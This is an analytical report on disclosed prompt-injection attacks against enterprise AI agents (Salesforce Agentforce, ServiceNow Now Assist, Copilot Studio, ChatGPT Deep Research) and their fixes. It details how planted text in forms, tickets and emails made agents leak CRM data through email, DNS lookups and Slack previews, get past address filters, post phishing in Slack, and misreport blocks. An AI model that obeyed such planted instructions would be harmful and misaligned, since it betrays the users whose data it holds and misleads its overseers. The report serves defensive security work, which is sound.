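In April 2026, seven months after the repair, another company, Capsule Security, showed that data could still leak. It had found prompt injection flaws in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Capsule called the Agentforce flaw PipeLeak.

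It starts the same way as ForcedLeak. An attacker puts instructions into a public lead form, and an employee later asks the agent to review or process the lead. In Capsule's demonstration, described in a news article reposted by longform.social, the agent used one tool to retrieve lead records and then emailed them to an outside recipient. One form submission was enough to extract leads in bulk.

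PipeLeak sent data out through the agent's email tool, so it did not have to get past the list of trusted addresses, which applies to web addresses in the agent's output. An email can also hold far more text than an image address. But PipeLeak needs an agent that can email outsiders, while ForcedLeak needed only one that could answer questions in a browser, so ForcedLeak probably threatened more companies.

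Capsule's researchers said that Salesforce had acknowledged the prompt injection, and according to the OECD entry, Salesforce issued a patch. But email is harder to restrict than images. Few salespeople would miss images from unfamiliar websites in an agent's answers, but writing to strangers is a large part of their job. Allowing the agent to email only people in the CRM wouldn't exclude the attacker, because the form collects contact details from every prospect. A person could check each email before it goes out, which would work as long as they read the whole email.

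### SalesBleed: one subagent, two tables

Zenity reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on June 1, 2026. The attacker again fills in a Web-to-Lead form and needs no login or stolen password. An employee later asks Agentforce to process the new lead, and the agent treats the planted text as part of the task.

Antipov points out that the lead stays in the table, so even if the model ignores the instructions at first, it may follow them each time an employee asks about that lead again. The attacker doesn't have to do anything more.

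Intruders with limited access to a system usually have to gain more rights before they can take anything valuable, a step called privilege escalation. SalesBleed did not require this step. 三村 reports that in Zenity's test environment, the General CRM subagent could already read both the leads table and the accounts table. Zenity's planted text entered through the leads table and contained instructions to retrieve company names and deal sizes from the accounts table. Antipov also lists email addresses. A permission check on each query would have found nothing wrong, since the subagent was authorized to make all of them.

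There are good reasons to give one subagent access to both tables. A salesperson who gets an enquiry will want to know whether the sender's employer is already a customer, and the agent can find out only by checking the accounts. But the subagent then reads text from strangers while it has access to the customer accounts.

### An address that the filter missed

The data still had to get past the list of trusted addresses. Antipov writes that the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so an untrusted address could pass it and still work in the browser.

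This kind of flaw arises when two programs parse the same text by different rules. Before the filter can compare an address with the list, it has to locate where the address begins and ends in the agent's answer. The browser does this separately when it displays the answer. If the filter does not recognise an address, it leaves the text unchanged, and the browser may then load the address. The link filter in EchoLeak failed in a similar way when it missed an alternative notation.

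A safer design would have the program that displays the answer treat everything as plain text by default, and create an image or link only from an address that the filter had fully parsed and found on the allowlist. A mistake in the filter would then break a legitimate link, which somebody would notice and report, instead of leaking customer data unnoticed.

Poireault reports that the data left through domain-name lookups, while Antipov describes a request for an image from the attacker's server. Both accounts can be true, because the browser looks up the server's domain name before it requests the image. If the data is part of that name, the lookup leaks it even if the request fails. A domain name is long enough to hold a company's name and the size of its deal.

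According to Antipov, Agentforce could report that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already gone, which might have falsely reassured the employee. Similarly, in SearchLeak the browser loaded an image before Copilot's safeguard had made it harmless. Antipov also compares the problem to a flaw found in September 2026 in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, where data could reach an attacker before the user pressed the button to allow it. A late warning may be worse than none, because an employee who reads that the system has blocked something has little reason to call the security team, and anyone who counts such messages will record the theft as a blocked attack.

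### SalesBleed in Slack

Zenity found a second way to get the data out without a click. When a link appears in a Slack message, Slack fetches the page behind it to build a preview. If the planted lead makes the agent post a link containing customer data, Slack contacts the attacker's server as soon as the message appears. The request comes from Slack's own servers, so neither the employee's browser nor the company's firewall can block it. Salesforce could have removed the link before the message reached Slack, but the faulty address check let it through.

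Unlike the first two, the third problem did not require data to leave the company. Agentforce's standard set of Slack tools, called Slack Knowledge, includes an action for replying to a thread. Antipov reports that the agent could post such replies without asking anyone to confirm them and without making it clear who had prompted the message. A stranger who filled in a web form could therefore get the company's own agent to post a phishing message, such as one linking to a fake login page, in an internal discussion.

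The injection needed no click, but a phishing message works only if somebody believes it and follows the link. That is more likely in Slack than in email. Staff are trained to distrust unexpected messages from outside, but this one comes from a tool their employer installed, in a channel that outsiders may not be able to see. 三村 says the agent had become a trusted internal sender. The missing name also meant that a colleague who found the message odd could not tell whom to ask about it. The employee who had asked about the lead might not have known that the agent had posted anything.

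Salesforce changed the confirmation settings of other agent actions in August 2025, citing prompt injection, but the Slack reply still ran without confirmation when Zenity tested it the following year. A company that secures actions individually has to decide which ones are dangerous, and replying to a thread may have seemed harmless compared with cancelling an order.

Salesforce repaired the three problems in stages. Poireault says it fixed the address filter on August 18, 2026, while Antipov and 三村 say the fix was confirmed on August 19. Both dates can be right if Zenity tested the repair the day after Salesforce made it. By August 20, Slack messages from the agent correctly showed who was behind them. The last change makes risky Slack actions ask the user for confirmation by default. Antipov and 三村 report that Zenity did not confirm this change until September 21, though Poireault treats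 the August repair as the last one. The whole process took sixteen weeks, and Zenity published three days later. SalesBleed has no CVE, and 三村 found no sign in the published material that anyone had used it in a real attack.

### Repairing the exit while the agent still obeys

Willison considers the route by which data leaves generally the easiest of the three conditions for data theft to remove. Salesforce took this approach in its response to ForcedLeak, and it made the attack harder. In 2025, an attacker needed about $5 and an expired domain. A year later, Zenity had to find a fault in how a filter recognised addresses. Salesforce has now corrected that fault too, so an attacker would need to find another.

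But the attacks in the three disclosures sent data out by four routes, using an image from a trusted domain, an email, a domain-name lookup and a Slack preview. The list of trusted addresses applied to all of these except the email, and it stopped the lookup and the preview only after Salesforce fixed the address check. Willison's objection to filters that catch most attacks applies equally to a fixed rule that covers nearly every route. Each new tool or chat service that a company connects to its agent can add another route.

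Defenders who check how data can leave an agent can also define those routes too narrowly. Zenity warns, in Poireault's summary, that an agent is at risk if it reads records from outsiders, can query sensitive data, and displays links, images or other rich content to users. These are close to Willison's three conditions, but his third is any means of communicating with the outside. An agent that answered only in plain text and could send email would not meet Zenity's third condition but would still be open to PipeLeak.

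Blocking every route for data to leave the company would not have prevented the phishing message in Slack, because the harm took place inside the company. As long as the model may follow instructions a stranger wrote in a lead, the stranger can try to use any action the agent can take. Confirmation prompts help only where someone has thought to require them.

A sales department has to read leads from outsiders, so the remaining condition it can restrict is the agent's access to private data. If the subagent that read Web-to-Lead submissions had been unable to open the accounts table, Zenity's planted lead might still have exposed other leads' details, but it could not have exposed the deal sizes.

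## ServiceNow: a support ticket that makes one agent call another

One way to keep planted text away from sensitive data is to give each job to a separate agent with only the tools for that job. ServiceNow divides work among its agents in roughly this way, but it also lets them call each other. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed that an attacker could plant a support ticket that exploited these calls to fetch data the attacker had no right to read.

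Companies use ServiceNow's software largely to handle internal requests, such as fixing a broken laptop or resetting a forgotten password. An employee describes the problem in a ticket, and support staff sort the tickets and deal with them. Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, includes agents that can do some of the reading and sorting.

### Whose rights the agent borrows

The attacker needs a basic account that can create a ticket and open it again later. They write instructions in the ticket's description and wait for a colleague with wider rights, such as an administrator, to ask an agent to sort or summarise the ticket.

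According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an access control list determines who may start an agent, and a separate user identity setting determines what the agent can read and do. By default, the agent runs under the identity of whoever started it, so it has an administrator's rights when an administrator asks it for a summary. When one agent calls another, ServiceNow checks whether the first agent's identity may start the second. The second agent then runs under the same identity by default, so it has the administrator's rights too. None of these checks depends on who wrote the ticket, so any agent in the chain can become a confused deputy, which here means that it uses the administrator's rights to follow the ticket author's instructions.

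A company can instead run an agent under a service account, which ServiceNow calls an AI user, when a job needs more rights than the person asking has. Agents can also start automatically, with no employee in the conversation. AppOmni's demonstration used the default identity and an administrator's question, so it is a review-triggered attack.

### How one agent finds another

Now Assist agents can work together even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. A program called the AiA ReAct Engine manages each task and hands parts of it to agents. When it needs another agent, a second program, the Orchestrator, looks for the most suitable one. This search is called agent discovery. It depends on three settings, and AppOmni found that all of them allowed it by default:

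- The language model has to support discovery, and both of the models that customers could choose did.
- The agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow groups them automatically when an administrator deploys them to the same chat assistant.
- The agent has to be marked as discoverable, which ServiceNow does when an administrator publishes it.

An administrator might publish a ticket-reading agent in March and a record-editing agent in June. If both go to the same assistant, the first can call the second, even though the administrator never decided to allow this. AppOmni says most users and even administrators don't know that the two programs behind discovery exist. ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent*, which covers the publishing step, tells administrators to choose which assistants may use the agent, but has no warning that agents in the same assistant may call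 each other.

### Copying a restricted ticket

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research on cloud business software, tested this with two prebuilt ServiceNow agents. One categorises support tickets by reading several of their fields. The other can read, create and update records in any table derived from ServiceNow's general task table, such as the support ticket table. He deployed both to a chat channel that only an administrator could use.

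Costello then created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's, and used that account to file a ticket with instructions planted in the description. The instructions required the agent to copy the description of a restricted ticket into this one before it could do its task, and suggested finding other agents if it could not do this alone. When the administrator had an agent process the ticket, the agents copied the restricted description. The low-privileged user could then read it by opening their own ticket.

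ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout AppOmni's test. AppOmni gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack could get past that protection but not how often.

The copied text went into the description field, so it presumably also replaced the planted instructions. Anyone who opened the ticket afterwards would have seen an ordinary support problem, though the wrong one, and would have had to check the ticket's history to find out how it got there.

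This theft did not require an administrator's rights. Help-desk staff routinely read other people's tickets, so the same copying should work when one of them asks the question, if they are allowed to use both agents. Costello's other tests depended more on who the victim was. In one, more elaborate planted text made an agent assign the administrator role to the attacker's account. This is much worse than one leaked ticket because the attacker could then log in and read whatever an administrator can, without using an agent. In another, on a system set up to send email, the agents emailed the contents of other records to an outside address.

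AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, in which planted text redirects a harmless agent and gets other agents on its team to do the harmful work. The term may confuse people who know second-order SQL injection, where a program safely stores an attacker's text and a later command runs it. By that older meaning, a planted sales lead is second-order too. AppOmni's version adds a second agent, so it is hard to judge the first agent's risk from its own tools. The categorising agent looks safe on its own, but an attacker who can control it may be able to use any tool its team has.

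### A ticket that carries the data out

In the attacks on Copilot, Gemini and Agentforce, stolen data had to reach a server or mailbox that the attacker controlled. In AppOmni's main demonstration, the data moved from one ticket to another inside ServiceNow, and the attacker collected it by opening their own ticket. A list of trusted web addresses, a content security policy or a firewall would not have stopped this, because no data left the system until the attacker logged in and read it, as any employee might. A ticket description can also hold far more text than a domain name can.

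Willison's third condition for data theft is a way to communicate with the outside. In a system that many people share, that condition should therefore include writing to any record that the attacker can read. An agent with no email tool or internet connection can still leak data this way, and comments, shared documents and calendar entries could all be used for it.

The attacker does need an account for this, which lowers the flaw's severity score and leaves a name on the ticket. The name may deter a disgruntled employee, but it does little to stop an intruder with a stolen password. Some companies create tickets automatically from incoming email, which could let an outsider plant the text without an account. The outsider could not open the ticket afterwards, so they would need another way to get the data, such as the email tool in Costello's test.

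The attack produces no unusual traffic, so defenders have to look at what the agents did. AppOmni recommends comparing the original request with the tools the agents used to fulfil it. An agent asked to categorise a ticket might have reason to read similar ones, but it has no obvious reason to paste one person's description into another's ticket.

### Flaw or configuration

Costello showed the attack to ServiceNow's security team and sent them a draft of his article. They replied that the system was working as designed. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, published in early 2026, ServiceNow did not treat the behaviour as a vulnerability, but it updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of letting agents communicate, crediting Costello and AppOmni.

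By contrast, ServiceNow patched another flaw that Costello reported in October 2025. The flaw, later named BodySnatcher, let an attacker with no account impersonate a user whose email address they knew. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) reports that ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts by October 30. The flaw received a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Security teams can learn from a CVE and a patch that a flaw exists and when it has been fixed. A risky setting comes with neither, so each customer has to find it and decide what to do.

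Costello largely accepts ServiceNow's description. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" and that the behaviour followed from default options, which he called easy to overlook. But he objects to those defaults and thinks agents should be able to call each other only if the company has chosen to allow it.

A user read a ticket that the access rules were supposed to keep from them, even though no access rule failed. ServiceNow can reasonably argue that customers are paying for cooperation between specialised agents, and that the administrator was entitled to read one ticket and edit the other, as the agents did. Calling this a configuration problem is fair only if the people responsible for the configuration know about it, and many probably don't. A team that doesn't know which agents it has can hardly know which of them can call each other. ITPro's *88%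 of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident” in the last year* (2026) reports on ServiceNow's own poll of security leaders, in which only 53% of security teams had a full and accurate record of their agents in production.

ServiceNow already requires customers to opt in to some similar features. By default, other companies' agents can't access the setup agent described in ServiceNow's *Initialize IA orchestrator AI agent*. That restriction protects against requests from unfamiliar agents, but it would not have helped in Costello's test, where every agent came from ServiceNow and only the text was hostile. His proposal to make agent discovery opt-in seems the better default, because it protects companies that have never heard of the feature and still lets others turn it on.

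### Supervised tools and separate teams

AppOmni mainly recommends supervised mode, in which a person must approve each action before the agent takes it, for tools that create, read, change or delete records, or send email. Costello told AdExchanger that putting a human in the loop was the only way to fix the problem, and acknowledged that this undercuts the automation customers want.

Supervision also depends on what the administrator notices. If they have asked an agent to categorise a ticket, they will expect it to update that ticket, so a request to approve an update may look routine. To spot the attack, they would have to read the new description and realise it came from somewhere else. A request to give somebody the administrator role should be easier to catch.

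A system-wide setting can override supervision and let agents run all their tools without approval. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists this override as off by default, so a company only needs to check that nobody has turned it on. Another setting in the reference keeps agents out of the Virtual Agent chat assistant, which would still answer questions. That would block this attack in the assistant, but the company would lose the agents' help there.

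The other main recommendation is to put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. The categorising agent could not have called the record-editing agent if they had been in separate teams. AppOmni concedes that attackers could still use planted text to misuse whatever tools remain in a team. A team that resolves tickets, for instance, has to be able to edit them and may reasonably look up how colleagues solved earlier problems, so it would have the tools to copy one ticket into another. Separation would still keep it away from tools that assign roles or send email.

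A third measure is monitoring with AgentGuard, an AppOmni product that detects and blocks prompt injection in ServiceNow agents. AppOmni (2025) announced it in the same month as the disclosure, and Costello's article promotes it. AppOmni therefore has a reason to stress the danger, although its two main recommendations use settings that ServiceNow customers already have.

### What ServiceNow has changed since

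The most useful change came in December 2025, when ServiceNow added role masking. A role is a named set of permissions, and an administrator may hold many of them. An agent that borrows someone's identity would otherwise get all of that person's roles, but masking limits it to those that are also on a list approved for the agent. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that administrators now have to configure masking for agents that borrow a user's identity.

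A sensible mask for the categorising agent would allow the ticket-handling role but not the administrator role. If the mask also limits any agent that the categorising agent calls, it should stop an attacker from using planted text to get their account promoted. It probably would not have prevented the main demonstration, because an agent that categorises everyone's tickets needs a role that can read them. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, updated in August 2026, masking does not apply to agents that run as an AI user. These are often the agents that a company has deliberately given extra rights. The same documentation states that each business unit sharing an agent can add to the list of roles its mask allows, so the mask may eventually exclude very little.

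ServiceNow has also put more work into detection. Now Assist Guardian, described in ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance*, uses a small language model to look for prompt injection while agents run. In April 2026, the company demonstrated a new feature of AI Control Tower, its tool for managing agents. TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* reports that the feature alerted an administrator to a prompt injection, showed which systems were affected and disabled the agent, and that ServiceNow planned to release it in August. If the alert comes only after an agent has copied a ticket into the attacker's ticket, disabling the agent prevents further theft but does not remove the copy.

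Agent discovery was still on by default when AdExchanger reported on it in early 2026. In September 2026, ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* still described agents that turn to the Orchestrator when they have difficulty and pass tasks to one another. The Orchestrator can now also shortlist agents when a workflow has more than about ten available. This helps it choose a suitable agent for a genuine request, but a large pool also lets planted text reach more tools. AppOmni recommends small, separate teams instead.

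## Copilot Studio: agents that start work when a message arrives

The planted ticket in AppOmni's test did nothing until an administrator asked an agent to process it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents without writing code, lets a company set an agent to start automatically whenever an email or a form arrives. Researchers at Zenity used an email to make such an agent send customer data to an outsider, and researchers at Capsule Security did the same with a form.

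### How an event trigger starts an agent

An event trigger starts an agent when something happens, such as a new email arriving in a chosen mailbox. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the trigger registers the event and sends the agent a message, called the payload, with information about the event and instructions. The agent then chooses which actions to take. A trigger can also run on a timer, for example every ten minutes.

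When an employee asks an assistant a question, an outsider's text reaches the model later, among the search results. An agent triggered by an email starts without an employee's question and receives the trigger's payload instead. If that payload includes the text of the email, the outsider's words reach the model in the same message as the builder's instructions.

This also affects whose permissions the agent uses. ServiceNow's agents run under the identity of whoever started them, but no user starts a triggered agent. Copilot Studio therefore uses the credentials of the agent's builder, and Microsoft warns builders of this before they publish. A stranger's email can then set off actions under the builder's name, even if the builder is asleep or has moved to another department. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, a preview of triggers that run with the end user's credentials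 was due on July 30, 2026.

### A copy of McKinsey's customer service agent

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio to handle customers' requests. Zenity built a simplified copy and attacked it, as Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes. The copy had four parts besides its standing instructions:

- a trigger on a customer service mailbox, which started the agent for email from any sender;
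- a knowledge file that listed the support representative for each customer account;
- a connection to a Salesforce customer database;
- a tool for sending email.

When a request came in, the agent identified the account, found the representative in the file, looked up the customer's history and emailed the representative what they needed to know.

The attacker needed only the mailbox address, which a company has to give its customers. The researchers first sent an email with instructions to reply with the names of the agent's knowledge sources, and the agent sent back the name of the file. In response to a second, very similar email, the agent sent a list of its tools. The list included a tool the researchers had not connected themselves, which Copilot Studio uses internally to search knowledge sources.

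They then sent a third email that named the file and asked for its contents. Within seconds, the agent emailed them the whole file. It held only about ten rows, but Zenity Labs says an agent can leak about 100 at a time. In a fourth email, they told the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool. The agent sent back dozens, as many as would fit in one message.

Zenity describes this last step as exfiltrating the company's entire CRM, which overstates it somewhat. The records came from a Salesforce sandbox, or test system, according to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025), and emptying a large database would take many emails. The test shows that a builder who copied the design Microsoft was advertising could end up with an agent that followed instructions from strangers. It doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked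 anything, because Zenity worked from a video, which may not have shown every safeguard. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) admits to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but calls this one "sobering reading".

### The email tool is the way out

SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains that Copilot and most other assistants cannot send email on their own, which is why attackers turned to tricks such as images. The agent in Zenity's attack already had the job of reading a message and sending an email about it. The attacker stole data through the same two steps with a different recipient, and needed no image, expired domain or faulty filter.

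How far a company can restrict the email tool depends on whom the agent has to write to. Zenity's copy wrote only to the company's own representatives, so a rule limiting it to company addresses would have blocked all four replies without interfering with its work. An agent that answers customers, such as the sales agent in PipeLeak, is much harder to restrict. Even letting it reply only to the sender would not help, because the sender is the attacker.

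Zenity Labs advises builders to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That would suit an agent that processes invoices from a few suppliers, but not one that handles a public mailbox, where the senders aren't known in advance. Administrators can also stop builders from adding event triggers, and Microsoft cites preventing data exfiltration as one reason to do so.

Attackers can also divert email through an agent that has no email tool. In August 2025, Zenity presented the Copilot Studio attack as part of AgentFlayer, a collection of attacks on agents that also covered ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Salesforce's Einstein and the programming tool Cursor. In the Einstein demonstration, described in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the researchers planted customer records through a web form, and a sales representative's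 routine question about recent cases triggered the attack. The agent then replaced customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attacker controlled. Each new address contained the old one in encoded form, so the attacker could tell who a message was meant for. Employees who emailed those customers would then have sent their messages to the attacker. Salesforce fixed the flaw on July 11, 2025.

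### Microsoft's first repair

Zenity reported the Copilot Studio attack on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March and issued a fix on April 24. When Zenity tried its emails again the next day, they no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000.

Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix relied mainly on a classifier that recognises prompt injections, and warned that other wordings would get through, though it reports no example. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, published in December 2025 by Tenable, another security company, supports the warning. It describes a test in which a simple injection made a Copilot Studio agent leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. Tenable typed its instructions into a chat, so the test did not cover triggers, but it shows that the platform's protection still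 missed some injections.

Michael Bargury, one of Zenity's founders, distinguishes soft boundaries, such as classifiers and safety training, from hard ones, much as Microsoft separates probabilistic from deterministic defences. According to The Decoder, Zenity complains that vendors often loosen hard boundaries under competitive pressure because these boundaries also limit what a product can do. A rule on who may receive the agent's email would be a hard boundary, and it would have barely reduced the usefulness of an agent like Zenity's copy.

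Bargury told Mitchell that this kind of hijacking "is not a vulnerability you can fix". Mitchell also reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar attacks, but does not say how Zenity counted them or whether it tested any.

### ShareLeak, from a form to Outlook

Capsule Security found another way into Copilot Studio agents on November 24, 2025, and later named it ShareLeak. The entry point was a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites and shared documents. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describes the form's comment field as public-facing, so an attacker would not have needed an account to plant text there.

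The attacker's comment imitated one of the system's messages. In Capsule's test, Copilot Studio added the comment to the agent's instructions without cleaning it first, and the agent followed it instead of its original task. The agent looked up customers in connected SharePoint Lists (simple shared tables) and emailed what it found to the attacker through Outlook. The data included names, addresses and phone numbers, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

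Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. Neither article explains why. The mechanisms may have flagged the request too late or may only have recorded it. The company's data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data on its way out, did not react. VentureBeat says this was because the agent used a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised.

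Microsoft confirmed the flaw on December 5 and patched it on its own servers on January 15, 2026, so customers had nothing to install. Capsule published its findings on April 15. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the public record of the flaw, confirms part of this account. It lists CVE-2026-21520 as a command injection flaw in Copilot Studio that lets an attacker without an account view sensitive information. It does not mention Capsule, SharePoint or prompt injection, so those details come from press reports of Capsule's findings.

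It is slightly less certain that a form's arrival triggered ShareLeak. The record lists the required user interaction as "none", but so did EchoLeak's rating, even though EchoLeak needed an employee to ask a question. VentureBeat's advice to check every agent that SharePoint forms trigger is better evidence, because it implies that a new form was enough to start an agent.

### Why the CVE drew notice

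Capsule called Microsoft's decision to assign a CVE "highly unusual" for a prompt injection flaw in a platform for building agents. EchoLeak had already received a CVE, but it attacked a Copilot assistant that Microsoft designs and runs. In Copilot Studio, the customer chooses the trigger, data and tools, so Microsoft could have blamed the customer's configuration, as ServiceNow did when AppOmni reported the behaviour of ServiceNow's agents. According to CSO Online, Salesforce called the method of extracting data in PipeLeak, Capsule's other finding, "configuration-specific". Microsoft had rated Zenity's attack on Copilot Studio as critical, but Zenity's timeline lists only an internal case number for it.

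The CVE attributes the ShareLeak flaw to the vendor, which seems right. A builder could have chosen a narrower set of tools, but could not have changed how Copilot Studio joined the comment to the agent's instructions.

Microsoft published the record on January 22, but administrators could not have learned from it that they should look at agents connected to forms. They had to wait for Capsule's disclosure in April. VentureBeat then advised customers to search their logs for signs of theft between November 24, when Capsule found the flaw, and January 15, when Microsoft patched it. The flaw must have existed before Capsule found it, so a search should go back to the day the customer first published the agent.

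### What the attacker gains when nobody has to ask

The attacks on Zenity's copy took seconds, while a review-triggered attack may not run until a staff member asks the right question, which could take weeks or never happen. An attacker who can start the agent at will can also automate the messages. Two days after Microsoft published the record for CVE-2026-21520, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked the flaw as automatable in an assessment attached to MITRE's record, and listed no known exploitation.

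The agent's replies may matter more to an attacker than its speed. Aim needed months of reverse engineering for EchoLeak, while Zenity's researchers used two emails to get the agent to list its own files and tools. The attacker can use each answer to make the next request more precise. An email that gets no answer is also informative, because the attacker knows the agent was running and can try another wording within minutes. By contrast, someone who has planted a sales lead cannot tell whether the model ignored it or nobody has asked about it yet. The builder's fixed credentials also make the results more predictable, because the agent has the same rights at every attempt.

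A salesperson who asks for a summary may notice an odd line in it, but only the recipient reads a triggered agent's output. Here the recipient is the attacker, so nobody at the company sees the attack as it happens. The attack does leave the attacker's emails in the customer service mailbox, and the agent's replies may be among its sent messages. Failed attempts could be easier to notice than successful ones, since an agent that ignores the planted instructions would presumably forward the strange email to a representative as usual. A company that asks its representatives to report such emails might learn of an attack before it succeeds.

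Logs are a less certain source. Datadog Security Labs described a past gap in Copilot Studio's logging. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to outsiders, and the log would have shown neither that change nor the outsiders' conversations. That was a different attack, but it is a reason to check that the log includes a triggered agent's runs before relying on it.

### What a reviewer would have seen

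Many companies would respond by putting a person back into the process. Salesforce recommended this after PipeLeak, and Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce turned on confirmation by default for emails that agents send. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that if a human has to approve every operation, "it's not really an agent". Capsule sells software that checks an agent's tool calls automatically, and it announced $7 million in funding on the day it disclosed the flaws. His objection applies only if a person must approve everything, and a company could require approval only before an email goes out.

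Neither Zenity nor Capsule included a reviewer in its tests, so the effect of one has to be a matter of inference. In Zenity's case, it depends on which step the person checks:

- **The incoming email.** Zenity's emails were quite plainly instructions to an AI agent, and an attentive reader would have stopped them. But the company would then be paying somebody to read all the mail that the agent was supposed to read. Attackers can also hide text from people, as Zenity did in another AgentFlayer demonstration, where the instructions in a document were too small and pale to see.
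- **The database lookup.** The reviewer would have seen a call to the Salesforce tool, which the agent uses for ordinary requests too. The only odd thing would have been that it asked for many customers instead of one, and only if the approval screen showed such details.
- **The outgoing email.** The reviewer would have seen an unfamiliar outside address above dozens of customer records, from an agent that normally writes only to colleagues. Most people would have refused.

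Reviewing outgoing mail would therefore probably have stopped both ShareLeak and the theft Zenity demonstrated, provided the approval screen showed the recipient and the full text. A request to approve "send email" with no further details would have looked the same as any other.

An attacker who expected a reviewer could instead plant instructions to include a single customer's phone number in an otherwise ordinary reply. If the agent answers customers, an outside recipient wouldn't look unusual. To catch the leak, the reviewer would have to look up whose number it was, and few people would do so for the hundredth reply of the day. Review would still reduce the damage, because the attacker would get one record at a time instead of dozens.

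Human review thus works best for agents that rarely write to outsiders. For those agents, a rule that blocks outside recipients does much the same job without relying on reviewers, who can get tired.

Both measures have a gap, which appeared in May 2026 in Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent. Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. This was presumably allowed because a message that stays with the user seemed harmless. But the email could contain images from outside websites, and when the user opened it, the requests for those images could carry data to an attacker, including links that let anyone download the user's files. A reviewer would not have seen the email before it was sent, and a rule that allowed only company addresses would have let it through.

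## ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: data sent out from OpenAI's servers

In most of the attacks described so far, the stolen data left from somewhere the victim's company could monitor, such as an employee's browser or the company's mail system. The Slack preview in SalesBleed was an exception, because Slack's servers made the request. OpenAI's servers also make ChatGPT's web requests, and in 2025 the security company Radware twice used this to extract personal data from a connected mailbox, in attacks it named ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent.

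### What a connector lets ChatGPT read

A connector links ChatGPT to the user's account with another service, such as Gmail, Google Drive, Slack or GitHub. The user signs in to that service and approves the access, and ChatGPT can then search the account during a conversation. Connectors left their test phase in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, and OpenAI now calls them apps. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that an app inherits the permissions of the connected service, so an employee who connects a work mailbox lets ChatGPT read the mail they can read, including mail from strangers.

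Radware's first target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025. It spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and files, then writes a report with sources. With Gmail connected, it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft because it reads private mail and mail from strangers in the same task and can open web pages.

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the request that carried the data. When Deep Research opens a page, OpenAI's servers make the request, and the employee's computer receives only the finished report. Radware calls a leak through the browser client-side and a leak through OpenAI's servers service-side.

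### ShadowLeak

Radware disclosed the flaw on September 18, 2025. According to its short advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), the attack required the victim to have connected Gmail to ChatGPT and allowed ChatGPT to browse the web. The attacker needed only the victim's email address.

Radware's longer account, also titled *ShadowLeak*, describes a test mailbox with a message from the personnel department that contained an employee's name and home address. The researchers added an email disguised as a follow-up about a company restructuring. It told ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find those details and open a web page with them in the URL. An attacker could format such text so that a person reading the email wouldn't see it. The user then asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a process for new employees. The agent read both messages and opened the page, which sent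 the details to a server the researchers controlled. ChatGPT did not ask the user to approve the request.

The attack was review-triggered, like EchoLeak, because nothing happened until the user asked about their mail, although Radware says it needed "no user action". ChatGPT has since gained tasks that could start such an attack without that question, because OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes them as starting when a new Gmail message arrives, as Copilot Studio's triggers do. A task pauses if one of its actions requires approval, so whether an attack could finish unattended depends largely on which actions the user has exempted.

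The researchers' first emails failed because ChatGPT treated a plain request to send personal data to an outside address as malicious. It also refused when the email claimed that the user had asked for the transfer. The researchers made progress by studying the tool that opened web pages, with help from the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. According to Radware, getting the model to accept the task as legitimate was fairly easy, but getting the tool to carry out a suspicious request was harder. The attack became reliable once the model disguised the data before the tool checked it.

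Radware also found no limit on which sites Deep Research could open, although OpenAI already restricted another way for data to leave, the images that ChatGPT could show in a user's browser.

### A success rate of 100% or 50%

Radware reports that the final version worked in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email with the same text as Radware's and says that it worked 50% of the time with the same request from the user.

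Both figures may be accurate. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version the day after its first report, and says the email it published was one of several that worked. OpenAI may have tested a different version, or the same one on a model it had since changed. Even at the lower figure of one in two, an attacker who made three attempts would have a seven-in-eight chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

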